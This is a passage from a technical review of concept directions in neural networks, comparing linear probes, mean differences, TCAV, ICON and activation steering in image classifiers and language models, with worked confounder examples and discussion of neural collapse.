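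The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because they chose the false positives for scoring high on the first probe, which pulls the second direction toward the first. Some false positives may also share real parts with the object, as a lorry shares wheels with a car. But the 74% is enough to show that accuracy on ordinary test images can't establish that an axis isolates one concept.

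They propose three other measures:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that don't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score splits a probe's score into contributions from each position in the image, and gives the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness tests whether the score stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect the concept, such as flipping the image or replacing its background.

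For a change that moves the latent vector by $\Delta z$, robustness along a unit vector $v$ is the average of

$$1 - \frac{|v^\top \Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|},$$

which is 1 if the change is perpendicular to the axis. The table compares an ordinary probe, the mean difference, and a "segmentation probe", which they trained to match its contributions to the object's outline. "Pooled" versions use one weight per channel instead of a separate weight for each position.

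| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation probe | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary probe, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation probe, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

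With new backgrounds, the mean difference is barely more accurate than guessing. The segmentation probe has the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so the usual check would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. Part of the drop may come from the editing, since an object pasted onto an unrelated scene is unlike anything the network was trained on. But the editing would affect all the directions, and the segmentation probe's accuracy fell much less.

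A random direction in a latent space of about 100,000 dimensions would have a robustness of 0.997, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction. Robustness is therefore informative only for a direction that also detects the concept. The difference of class means has a robustness of 0.908, so replacing the background changes the score along it far more than the score along a random direction.

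When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues went from 10 to 250 examples per set, the accuracy of the ordinary probe and the segmentation probe rose, while that of the mean difference stayed about the same. They attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 images of a concept share a background feature, the one exception hardly moves the mean, whereas a trained classifier can adjust its boundary to it. They still recommend the mean difference when examples are few, and suggest that it may be useful for removing biases because it includes everything that correlates with the concept.

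Checking which parts of an image contribute to the score can reveal a confounder that no one had listed. For "building", many probes relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling made this much less common. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the false-positive direction from the ordinary one, and in the picture they generated for "car", vegetation and road became less prominent. This is orthogonalisation again, and they leave open whether it works better than adding the false positives to the training data as negative examples.

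### The comparison set and the luck of the draw

A concept axis for "striped" needs images that aren't striped, and researchers tend to pick these casually. *Concept activation vectors* makes the consequences explicit by treating the estimated direction as a random vector. If the sets have $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent examples, the estimated mean difference has

$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\Delta\mu}] = \mu_B - \mu_A, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\widehat{\Delta\mu}) = \frac{1}{n_A}\Sigma_A + \frac{1}{n_B}\Sigma_B .$$

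The comparison set A matters as much as the concept set in both formulas. Its mean determines where the axis points, and its covariance and size help determine how much the axis varies from one draw to the next. In one experiment, the concept was "blue" and the comparison inputs were pure noise. A direction that separates blue pictures from noise could depend on smoothness as much as on colour.

The choice of comparison set can reverse a conclusion about the same network. Suppose the later layers in the grass example compute a class score of $z_1 - 4z_2$, so shape raises it and grass lowers it. TCAV, the sensitivity test that Pahde and colleagues used, measures the share of images for which a small step along the concept axis raises the score. With A as the comparison set, the step changes the score in proportion to $2 - 4 \times 0.6 = -0.4$. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and shape appears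 to lower the class score. With a comparison set in which 80% of the images show grass, the axis is $(2, 0)$, the change is positive, and the TCAV score is 1.

*Concept activation vectors* also examines a worst case, in which an attacker manipulates the axis in a ResNet-18 to shift the sensitivities of three image classes toward chosen signs. Because the attack works directly on the latent space, it shows how fragile the test can be, but not that an innocent-looking set of comparison images would have the same effect.

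The covariance formula also explains why groups of eight images are a problem. In Delzer and Bender's most imbalanced data, a direction within one class is computed from the difference between the means of 8 images and 392 images, so its covariance is about $0.13\,\Sigma$. In a latent space of 512 dimensions with variance 1 in each, the error would have a typical length of 8. In another version of their data, where one class has 200 images of each kind, the error would have a length of about 2.3. Adding common images wouldn't help in the first case, because nearly all of the variance comes from the eight rare images.

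A more precise direction doesn't always give a more stable TCAV score. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) attribute this to TCAV counting only whether each sensitivity is positive. For one image, they model the estimated sensitivity as $S_N \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2/N)$, where $\mu$ is the true sensitivity, $N$ the number of examples used to compute the axis and $\sigma$ the noise per example. The estimate is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the concept has no influence, $\mu$ is zero and this probability is 1/2 for any $N$.

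To deal with this, researchers usually divide their examples into batches, compute an axis and a score for each batch, and average the scores. This produces several noisy axes instead of one good one. Schnoor and colleagues use all the examples for a single axis and replace the yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S_N)$, which stays near one half when the sensitivity is near zero. With $\alpha = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$ and a flat prior on $\mu$, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Another choice of $\alpha$ gives the same average as the batch method with roughly a third less variance. For a whole class, they first divide each image's sensitivity by its own standard deviation, because uncertainty in the axis affects the sensitivity of some images more than others.

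The smooth score accounts for sampling noise but not for confounders. In the grass example, the true sensitivity along the mixed axis is −0.4. With $\sigma = 4$, the score at that value would be 0.31 for 25 examples and 0.02 for 400. More data would therefore make a researcher more confident in the false conclusion that shape counts against the class.

### Modelling many concepts at once

If the confounders are labeled too, one can estimate all the directions together. The difference of class means is the coefficient from regressing each latent coordinate on a single label. Adding a label for grass to that regression gives $(2, 0)$ for shape and $(0, 1)$ for grass, without discarding any images. The estimates become less reliable as the labels become more correlated. At the example's correlation of 0.6, the variance of each estimate is about 1.6 times what it would be with uncorrelated labels,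 and at 0.95 it is about ten times.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, designed a method for auditing networks with many overlapping labels. It divides the variance of a layer's latent vectors among the concepts and the outcome that the network predicts, such as a diagnosis:

1. Standardise every latent coordinate and every label, including the outcome.
2. Find the weighted sum of latent coordinates and the weighted sum of labels that have the highest covariance with each other. Subtract what these account for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between latent coordinates and labels.
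3. For each pair, rank the labels by the size of their weights. Predict the latent sum from the top label, then add the other labels one at a time, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
4. Add up the credits for each label, and report the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

The ranking in the third step determines which label is credited with the variance that labels share. Suppose sex alone explains 30% of a latent sum, income alone 20%, and both together 35%. Separate analyses would report 30% and 20%, which add up to 15 points more than the two labels explain together. ICON credits sex with 30% and income with 5%. This keeps a label from looking important merely because it correlates with another, but it is a convention, and income would get too little credit if the layer encoded both.

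Rane and colleagues tested the method on ToyBrains, a set of simulated images generated from a known causal graph. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the image, and two of those were confounders that also influenced the outcome. The other 85 did not affect the image, though 60 of them correlated with a concept that did. They measured a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from setting the concept to its different values in the graph. They tested 90 trained networks, using 500 images and 30 concepts for each audit.

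The error measure ran from 0 for exact recovery to 1 for complete disagreement. ICON's average errors in the last two hidden layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods in each layer. At the final output, which is a single number, an ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. Rane and colleagues caution that part of the error for probes and concept axes is a difference of scale, because their scores aren't shares of variance. This caution doesn't apply to the best of the other methods, which were based on variance.

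Linear probes and ICON differed most clearly in how they handled correlated concepts. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concept increased by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it increased by a factor of at most 1.2.

Rane and colleagues included the mean difference in a test on skin cancer images. They trained a classifier without any images that showed a microscope lens, so it could not have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma. They then audited it on sets of images in which they had added a lens to a share of the melanomas and to no other class. The correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across these sets. ICON's estimate of the lens's importance in the last two layers was below 1% in every set. The linear probe's estimate was as high as 12%, and TCAV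 scores based on the mean difference also stayed high. In a second series, the lens appeared in up to 90% of the melanomas used for training, and ICON's estimate for the lens at the output rose to 43%.

For real brain scans, nobody knows which concepts a network actually uses. A network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people was 60.0% accurate, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing. This is consistent with ICON's attribution, although the retrained network also had fewer examples to learn from. In a network that estimates age, a linear probe ranked employment status highest after age itself, while ICON attributed almost none of the output to it. A statistical test also found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate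 once age and the other concepts were held fixed. Retired people are mostly old, which would explain the probe's result.

A joint model can adjust only for the concepts on its list. It also assumes that the layer encodes them linearly, so it doesn't adjust for the nonlinear part of a listed confounder. ICON does measure how much of the output's variance remains unexplained. In the age network, the 30 concepts and age together left about 22% unexplained, but the method doesn't show whether this is due to a missing concept or to a nonlinear encoding of the listed ones.

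## Does moving along the direction change the model's decision, and what does that show?

Adding a direction to a latent vector and running the remaining layers tests how those layers respond to the change, which class means and covariances don't measure. The result depends on the direction, the distance moved, the layer, and the baseline used for comparison.

### Reading and steering along one family of directions

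Sadeghi and Becker ran the most systematic comparison of the two uses, working with one middle layer from each of three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have several true and false answers, and sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

For each model and concept, they computed 14 directions, ranging from a discriminant with almost the full covariance correction to the plain mean difference. The regularisation constant $\lambda$ controls how much of the correction is applied. It is expressed in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. At $\lambda = \tau$, the estimated covariance and a spherical one have equal weight, and at $\lambda = 1000\tau$ the correction has almost disappeared.

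Each direction was then tested on held-out examples, both as a probe and as a steering direction. The probe test checked whether the direction ranked texts with the concept above texts without it. The steering test checked whether moving along the direction changed the model's output. For truthfulness, the output measure was the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model received the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

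Steps of equal length don't give a fair comparison, because some directions disturb the whole model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured a side effect on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences,

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the added vector. They compared all directions at the same small $K$, the one that a modest step along the mean difference produces.

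The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 and lay near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. The best steering directions lay much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect of an intermediate direction divided by that of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker chose the intermediate direction using one half of the held-out examples and measured the ratio on the other half.

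| Concept | Model | Best for reading | Best for steering | Steering ratio | Ratio with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

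For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect. No direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe initially appeared to steer about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction appeared to steer 27% to 56% more strongly.

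Most of that gain came from a mismatch between the texts. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The ratio of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is also misleading. It is high mainly because its denominator, the effect of the mean difference, fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they dropped an instruction from the prompt to match the texts. The separation between reading and steering remained in all six combinations.

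Much of this follows from assuming that the output responds only to the part of the push along $\Delta\mu$. The effect of another direction, relative to that of $\Delta\mu$, is then the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by how much stronger its push can be for the same side effect. Near the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the allowed push was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The formula predicted where the best steering directions lay in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so part of the push perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$ also affected the output there.

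In the most extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, yet adding it still moved the answers the right way. This fits EleutherAI's theorem, which guarantees only the sign of the effect.

### Other layers and other models

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference has almost no effect. The two ranges overlapped in four of the other 59 combinations.

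Layer depth affected steering far more than probing. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.94 at layer 28. Steering along the mean difference changed the answer margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28. The two steering effects aren't strictly comparable because each layer had its own side-effect limit, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold drop. Sentiment steering stayed strong in the late layers, so steering doesn't always weaken with depth.

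A direction can also be transferred to another model through a linear map between the two latent spaces. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement, so the source-to-target map applies to it directly, but a probe scores vectors, so transferring it requires the transpose of the target-to-source map. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 pairs, but AUROC understates losses near its maximum of 1, and on a scale without that ceiling the count falls to 9 of 12. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering.

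The sentiment directions transferred from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but they still steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own direction did. Quite different vectors can therefore have similar effects, so successful steering with one of them doesn't identify a unique sentiment direction.

The evidence comes from single directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, mostly at one layer each. Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested the truthfulness directions on the same dataset, though with different questions. They measured margins and word probabilities, so a step that widens the margin may not change the answer the model would give. They also had fewer examples than dimensions, so the end of the family with the smallest $\lambda$ is not the true discriminant.

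### When detection, steering and removal disagree

Sadeghi and Becker cite *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for controlling language models, in which a trained probe and the mean difference could detect concepts equally well but differed when used to intervene. *AxBench* is best known for the result that simple baselines steered better than directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a latent vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

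That result may reflect the choice of dictionary entry as much as the dictionary itself. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the entries with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trained matrices to its weights. A low steering score for one direction is therefore weak evidence that the latent space has no better one.

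The benchmark's detection scores need similar care. *AxBench* scores every token of a text and keeps the highest score. Sadeghi and Becker tried that rule with directions computed from last tokens, and AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. They didn't recompute the directions from all the tokens, so the drop reflects the mismatch between fitting on last tokens and scoring on all tokens more than a flaw in the rule.

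A 2023 experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat used about 13,700 pairs of short scenarios, each labeled to show which scenario was more pleasant. For instance, forgetting a protective mask on a visit to a pet store is more pleasant than forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home. The experimenters computed directions in several ways, then used them to classify new pairs and to steer the model's continuations. They also added a third test, in which they used the directions to remove the information about pleasantness.

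Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%. Subtracting the latent vector for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave about 78% without any training data. The experimenters also tested random directions, choosing the sign of each so that it pointed toward the pleasant side. These reached about 60% in the later layers, so an accuracy of 60% would not have shown that a direction was meaningful.

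To test steering, they generated one continuation with each direction added and another with it subtracted, then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the first was more positive. Most directions worked, with the best results in the middle layers. The logistic direction did significantly worse than the others in later layers. The experimenters suspect that it relied on correlations that help with classification but don't affect the layers that follow.

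The directions ranked differently again when the experimenters ablated them. After they ablated the logistic direction or the "Love" minus "Hate" direction, a new classifier did as well as one trained with nothing removed. Ablating the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, the least-squares erasure method. Even then, a classifier trained on fresh examples stayed above 50%, while one trained on the examples used to compute the direction fell to chance. The edit made the estimated class means equal, but the true means only nearly equal.

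These outcomes are compatible. A rough approximation is enough for steering, whereas only ablating the mean difference itself makes the class means equal.

### Images that stay readable after the model has used them

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) tested mean differences in LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images. The model receives an image as a series of tokens, each with a latent vector at every layer. The researchers averaged these vectors over the image and trained linear probes on the averages to identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes were accurate throughout the model, roughly matching classifiers built on modern image encoders.

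To steer the model, the researchers drew random pairs of classes, subtracted one class mean from the other, and added the difference at every image token. They then asked the model questions about the picture. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved toward the target class, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. When the researchers steered a photograph of hay bales toward "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. With a photograph of a live chicken, moderate steering produced a description of a roast chicken, and stronger steering produced a description of a pizza.

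A push of the same size had less effect in deeper layers, although probes could still decode the class there. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the latent vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in early layers but barely affected their coherence after layer 12. By then the model has apparently copied the information it uses from the image tokens to the text tokens, and what remains in the image tokens can be decoded but is no longer used. Coherence is an indirect measure, since a fluent description can be wrong about the picture, but the weaker steering effect in deeper layers supports the same explanation.

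Two directions derived from words steered the model no better than random vectors. One was the difference between the output vectors of the two class names, and the other was the difference between the latent vectors the model computes when it reads those names. So a direction can have an obvious verbal meaning and still have no effect at the tokens where it is applied.

### TCAV and very small steps

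The TCAV sensitivity test also examines the later layers, but with a step that shrinks to nothing. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). For a latent vector $z$, a concept axis $v$ of length one and the score $h_k$ of class $k$, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{h_k(z + \varepsilon v) - h_k(z)}{\varepsilon} = v^\top \nabla h_k(z).$$

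Unlike a probe's accuracy, the TCAV score, the share of images with a positive sensitivity, can change if someone replaces the later layers.

A derivative describes the network only very near $z$. Suppose the later layers compute $h(z) = 10\max(0,\, z_1 - 1)$. At $z_1 = 0$ the derivative is zero, so TCAV registers no sensitivity, but raising $z_1$ by 2 raises the score by 10. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore takes a finite step along the axis and runs the later layers on the result. The TCAV score also counts only the signs of the derivatives, so even a score of 1 can come from a tiny influence.

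Researchers can also repeat the test with many random comparison sets, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes, and check whether the scores differ from those of random vectors. This guards against noise in the axis. In Pahde and colleagues' generated bird images, such noise in a support-vector direction made a wing appear to lower one classifier's score for a class when the correct influence was positive. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that axes for the same concept in different layers may have no common effect, so a result at one layer may not hold at the next.

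Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, examined the last step of a classifier, where the score is usually affine, $h_k(z) = w_k^\top z + b_k$. Its gradient is $w_k$ for every image, so

$$S(z) = w_k^\top v .$$

The sensitivity no longer depends on the image, so for any one axis the TCAV score is 1 if the dot product is positive and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes one multiplication instead of a pass through the data. E-TCAV uses this score in place of the scores at the preceding few layers, with the mean difference as the axis. In the timing tests, it shortened the computation by 13% to 32%.

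The shortcut is only as reliable as the agreement between layers. Aslam and colleagues define agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores. It was mostly above 0.75 within the last few layers, with large exceptions. In a DenseNet121 trained on faces, agreement between the final pooling layer and the last dense layer before it was 0.20. In ResNet50, for the concept "stripes" and several animal classes, it fell to 0.24 five layers back. Two scores on the same side of 0.5 can differ by at most 0.5, so with agreement this low, the two layers' scores must have been on opposite sides of 0.5 for some concepts.

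On most of the datasets, results varied less between repeated runs with the mean difference than with a support-vector machine. In one test of a network trained to tell blond hair from other hair, the result in every run at every layer was that a necktie counted toward "not blond". Aslam and colleagues take this as confirmation that the axis is right, because blond people in the data rarely wear neckties and the network may have learned that shortcut. But they built the axis from photographs with and without neckties, and mostly men wear neckties, so the axis probably also includes gender. The stable score would look the same if the network used gender and ignored neckties.

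### Neural collapse in the last layer

In the last layer, theory gives a reason to expect the mean difference to match what the decision reads. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the effect, neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It appears when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. Four things happen to the last latent vectors:

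- The vectors of each class draw together until they nearly coincide with their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The output weights $w_k$ line up with these centred means.
- The classifier's decision becomes the same as picking the nearest class mean.

With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centred means is $-1/(K-1)$. With two classes the means point in opposite directions, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with 1,000 any two are almost perpendicular.

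*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) writes the alignment as $w_k = \gamma\mu_k$ with one positive constant $\gamma$ for all classes. If the means are centred, the log-odds of class B against class A change with $z$ along

$$w_B - w_A = \gamma(\mu_B - \mu_A) = \gamma\,\Delta\mu .$$

The choice between A and B then depends only on position along the mean difference, and adding $\Delta\mu$ raises the log-odds of B against A more than any other step of the same length. Because the means are equally far apart, the same step also raises the log-odds of each remaining class against A by half as much, so it isn't specific to B.

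Real networks only approach full neural collapse. The theory assumes balanced classes and a last layer with at least $K-1$ dimensions. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. Collapse may also be confined to the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet18 whose test images did not collapse. It also shows settings where more collapse on the training set accompanied worse performance on new data.

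The argument doesn't extend to earlier layers, because $w_k$ multiplies only the last latent vector. At an earlier layer, the relevant direction is the gradient of $h$, which differs from input to input. Later studies found collapse before the last layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites findings of a weaker form in intermediate layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports related patterns in networks that predict numbers and cites earlier work that defines collapse for language models. But tight, evenly spaced clusters at an earlier layer don't determine how the next layers combine the coordinates.

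Neural collapse also concerns the classes the network was trained to distinguish, and "striped" isn't one of ImageNet's classes. With complete collapse, the last layer would place all zebras at one point, so no axis there could separate a zebra with bold stripes from one with faint stripes. The alignment therefore supports using the difference between two output classes' means in the last layer, but gives little support for an axis for some other concept.

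### Successful steering by the wrong property

The shape-and-background example shows how a correct experiment can lead to a false conclusion. There the first coordinate stood for shape and the second for grass, and the confounded difference of class means was $(2, 0.6)$. Let the later layers read only the background:

$$h(z) = 5z_2 .$$

Suppose a researcher labels $(2, 0.6)$ "shape" and adds it to a latent vector. The score rises by $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ for every image, as the researcher expected, but the rise comes entirely from the grass coordinate. The classifier never uses shape, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the rise that it does. If grass is balanced between the classes, the difference of class means is $(2, 0)$, and adding it doesn't change the score.

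The experiment couldn't show which of the properties mixed into the direction was responsible. The necktie result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Large steps

A long step can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. Suppose the score in the example has an extra term:

$$h(z) = 5z_2 + 10\max(0,\, z_1 - 6).$$

In class B, the shape coordinate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the class is Gaussian, only about 3 in 100,000 of its images exceed 6, so for practically every real image, shape has no effect on the score. Adding the balanced difference to A's mean once doesn't change the score either. Adding four times the difference moves shape to 8 and raises the score by 20. This shows that the network responds to shape at a value no ordinary image reaches.

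Mahalanobis distance under the class-conditional Gaussian is a useful check on whether a step has left the data. The point with shape 8 fails this check because it lies six standard deviations above B's mean. A small distance doesn't guarantee that a point is still within the data, since real latent vectors are often not Gaussian, but a very large one is a good reason to distrust the result.

Steps of the same relative length can also have very different side effects. At the layer Sadeghi and Becker used, Gemma's latent vectors had a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 and 40 in the other two models. In Gemma, a step one tenth as long as the latent vector had a side effect about 100 times what they allowed, so they used steps ten times shorter. For small steps, the side effect grows with the square of the step's length, so doubling a step roughly quadruples its side effect, while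 its effect on the concept roughly doubles.

### Controls

Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions and compared the effect of the mean difference with that of a random direction. They separated uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, from confident errors, which it repeated in at least four.

| Change in declined answers (percentage points) | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
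|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, mean difference | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text, so most of the change in the first row comes from the particular direction. The control also shows that the corrected answers are not good evidence that steering recovers hidden knowledge. Among the wrong answers for which the model had given a correct answer in another attempt, steering along the chosen direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

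Comparing a concept direction with random directions doesn't reveal a confounder. Suppose the shape-and-background plane belongs to a latent space of 1,000 dimensions and the output still depends only on grass. A random step as long as $(2, 0.6)$ typically changes the score by about 0.33. A step of the same length along the confounded direction changes it by 3, so that direction would easily pass the test.

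Matching the side effect can also mislead, because directions that disturb neutral text equally may still differ in how much they disturb the task. This happened when Sadeghi and Becker rotated latent vectors toward a direction instead of adding the direction to them. They rotated only vectors whose angle to the direction met a condition. For intermediate directions in LLaMA and Qwen, this condition allowed two to ten times as much rotation on task texts as on neutral ones. Those directions were therefore applied more strongly to the task at the same nominal side effect, which makes their apparent advantage over the mean difference unreliable. Still, in the four cases where the comparison was possible, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

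Ablation avoids large steps along the direction, but it also removes whatever is mixed into the direction. Ablating $(2, 0.6)$ from an image of B with grass, $(2, 1)$, lowers the score $5z_2$ from 5 to 1.8. For an image of B without grass, $(2, 0)$, the score falls from 0 to −2.8. The researcher would again conclude that shape matters. Ablating the balanced direction leaves both scores unchanged.

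In this example, the confound can be revealed by recomputing the direction separately for images with and without grass. The class means differ by $(2, 0)$ in both groups, and moving along this direction doesn't change the score, so the original effect came from the background. Changing the shape in the picture while keeping the background would show the same thing. Testing the confounded direction on new images wouldn't help, because adding it raises the score of any image by 3.

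Fabien's work on gender directions shows why directions found by search should be tested in new contexts. He used gradient descent to find a direction such that swapping the components along it between a "he" sentence and a "she" sentence best made each produce the other's output. In GPT-J, a direction trained on simple English patterns also worked on harder sentences and on French ones, which suggested that it represented gender in general. He later reported two results that made him less confident in the method. The method worked much less well on ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped, where ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks designed to measure it.
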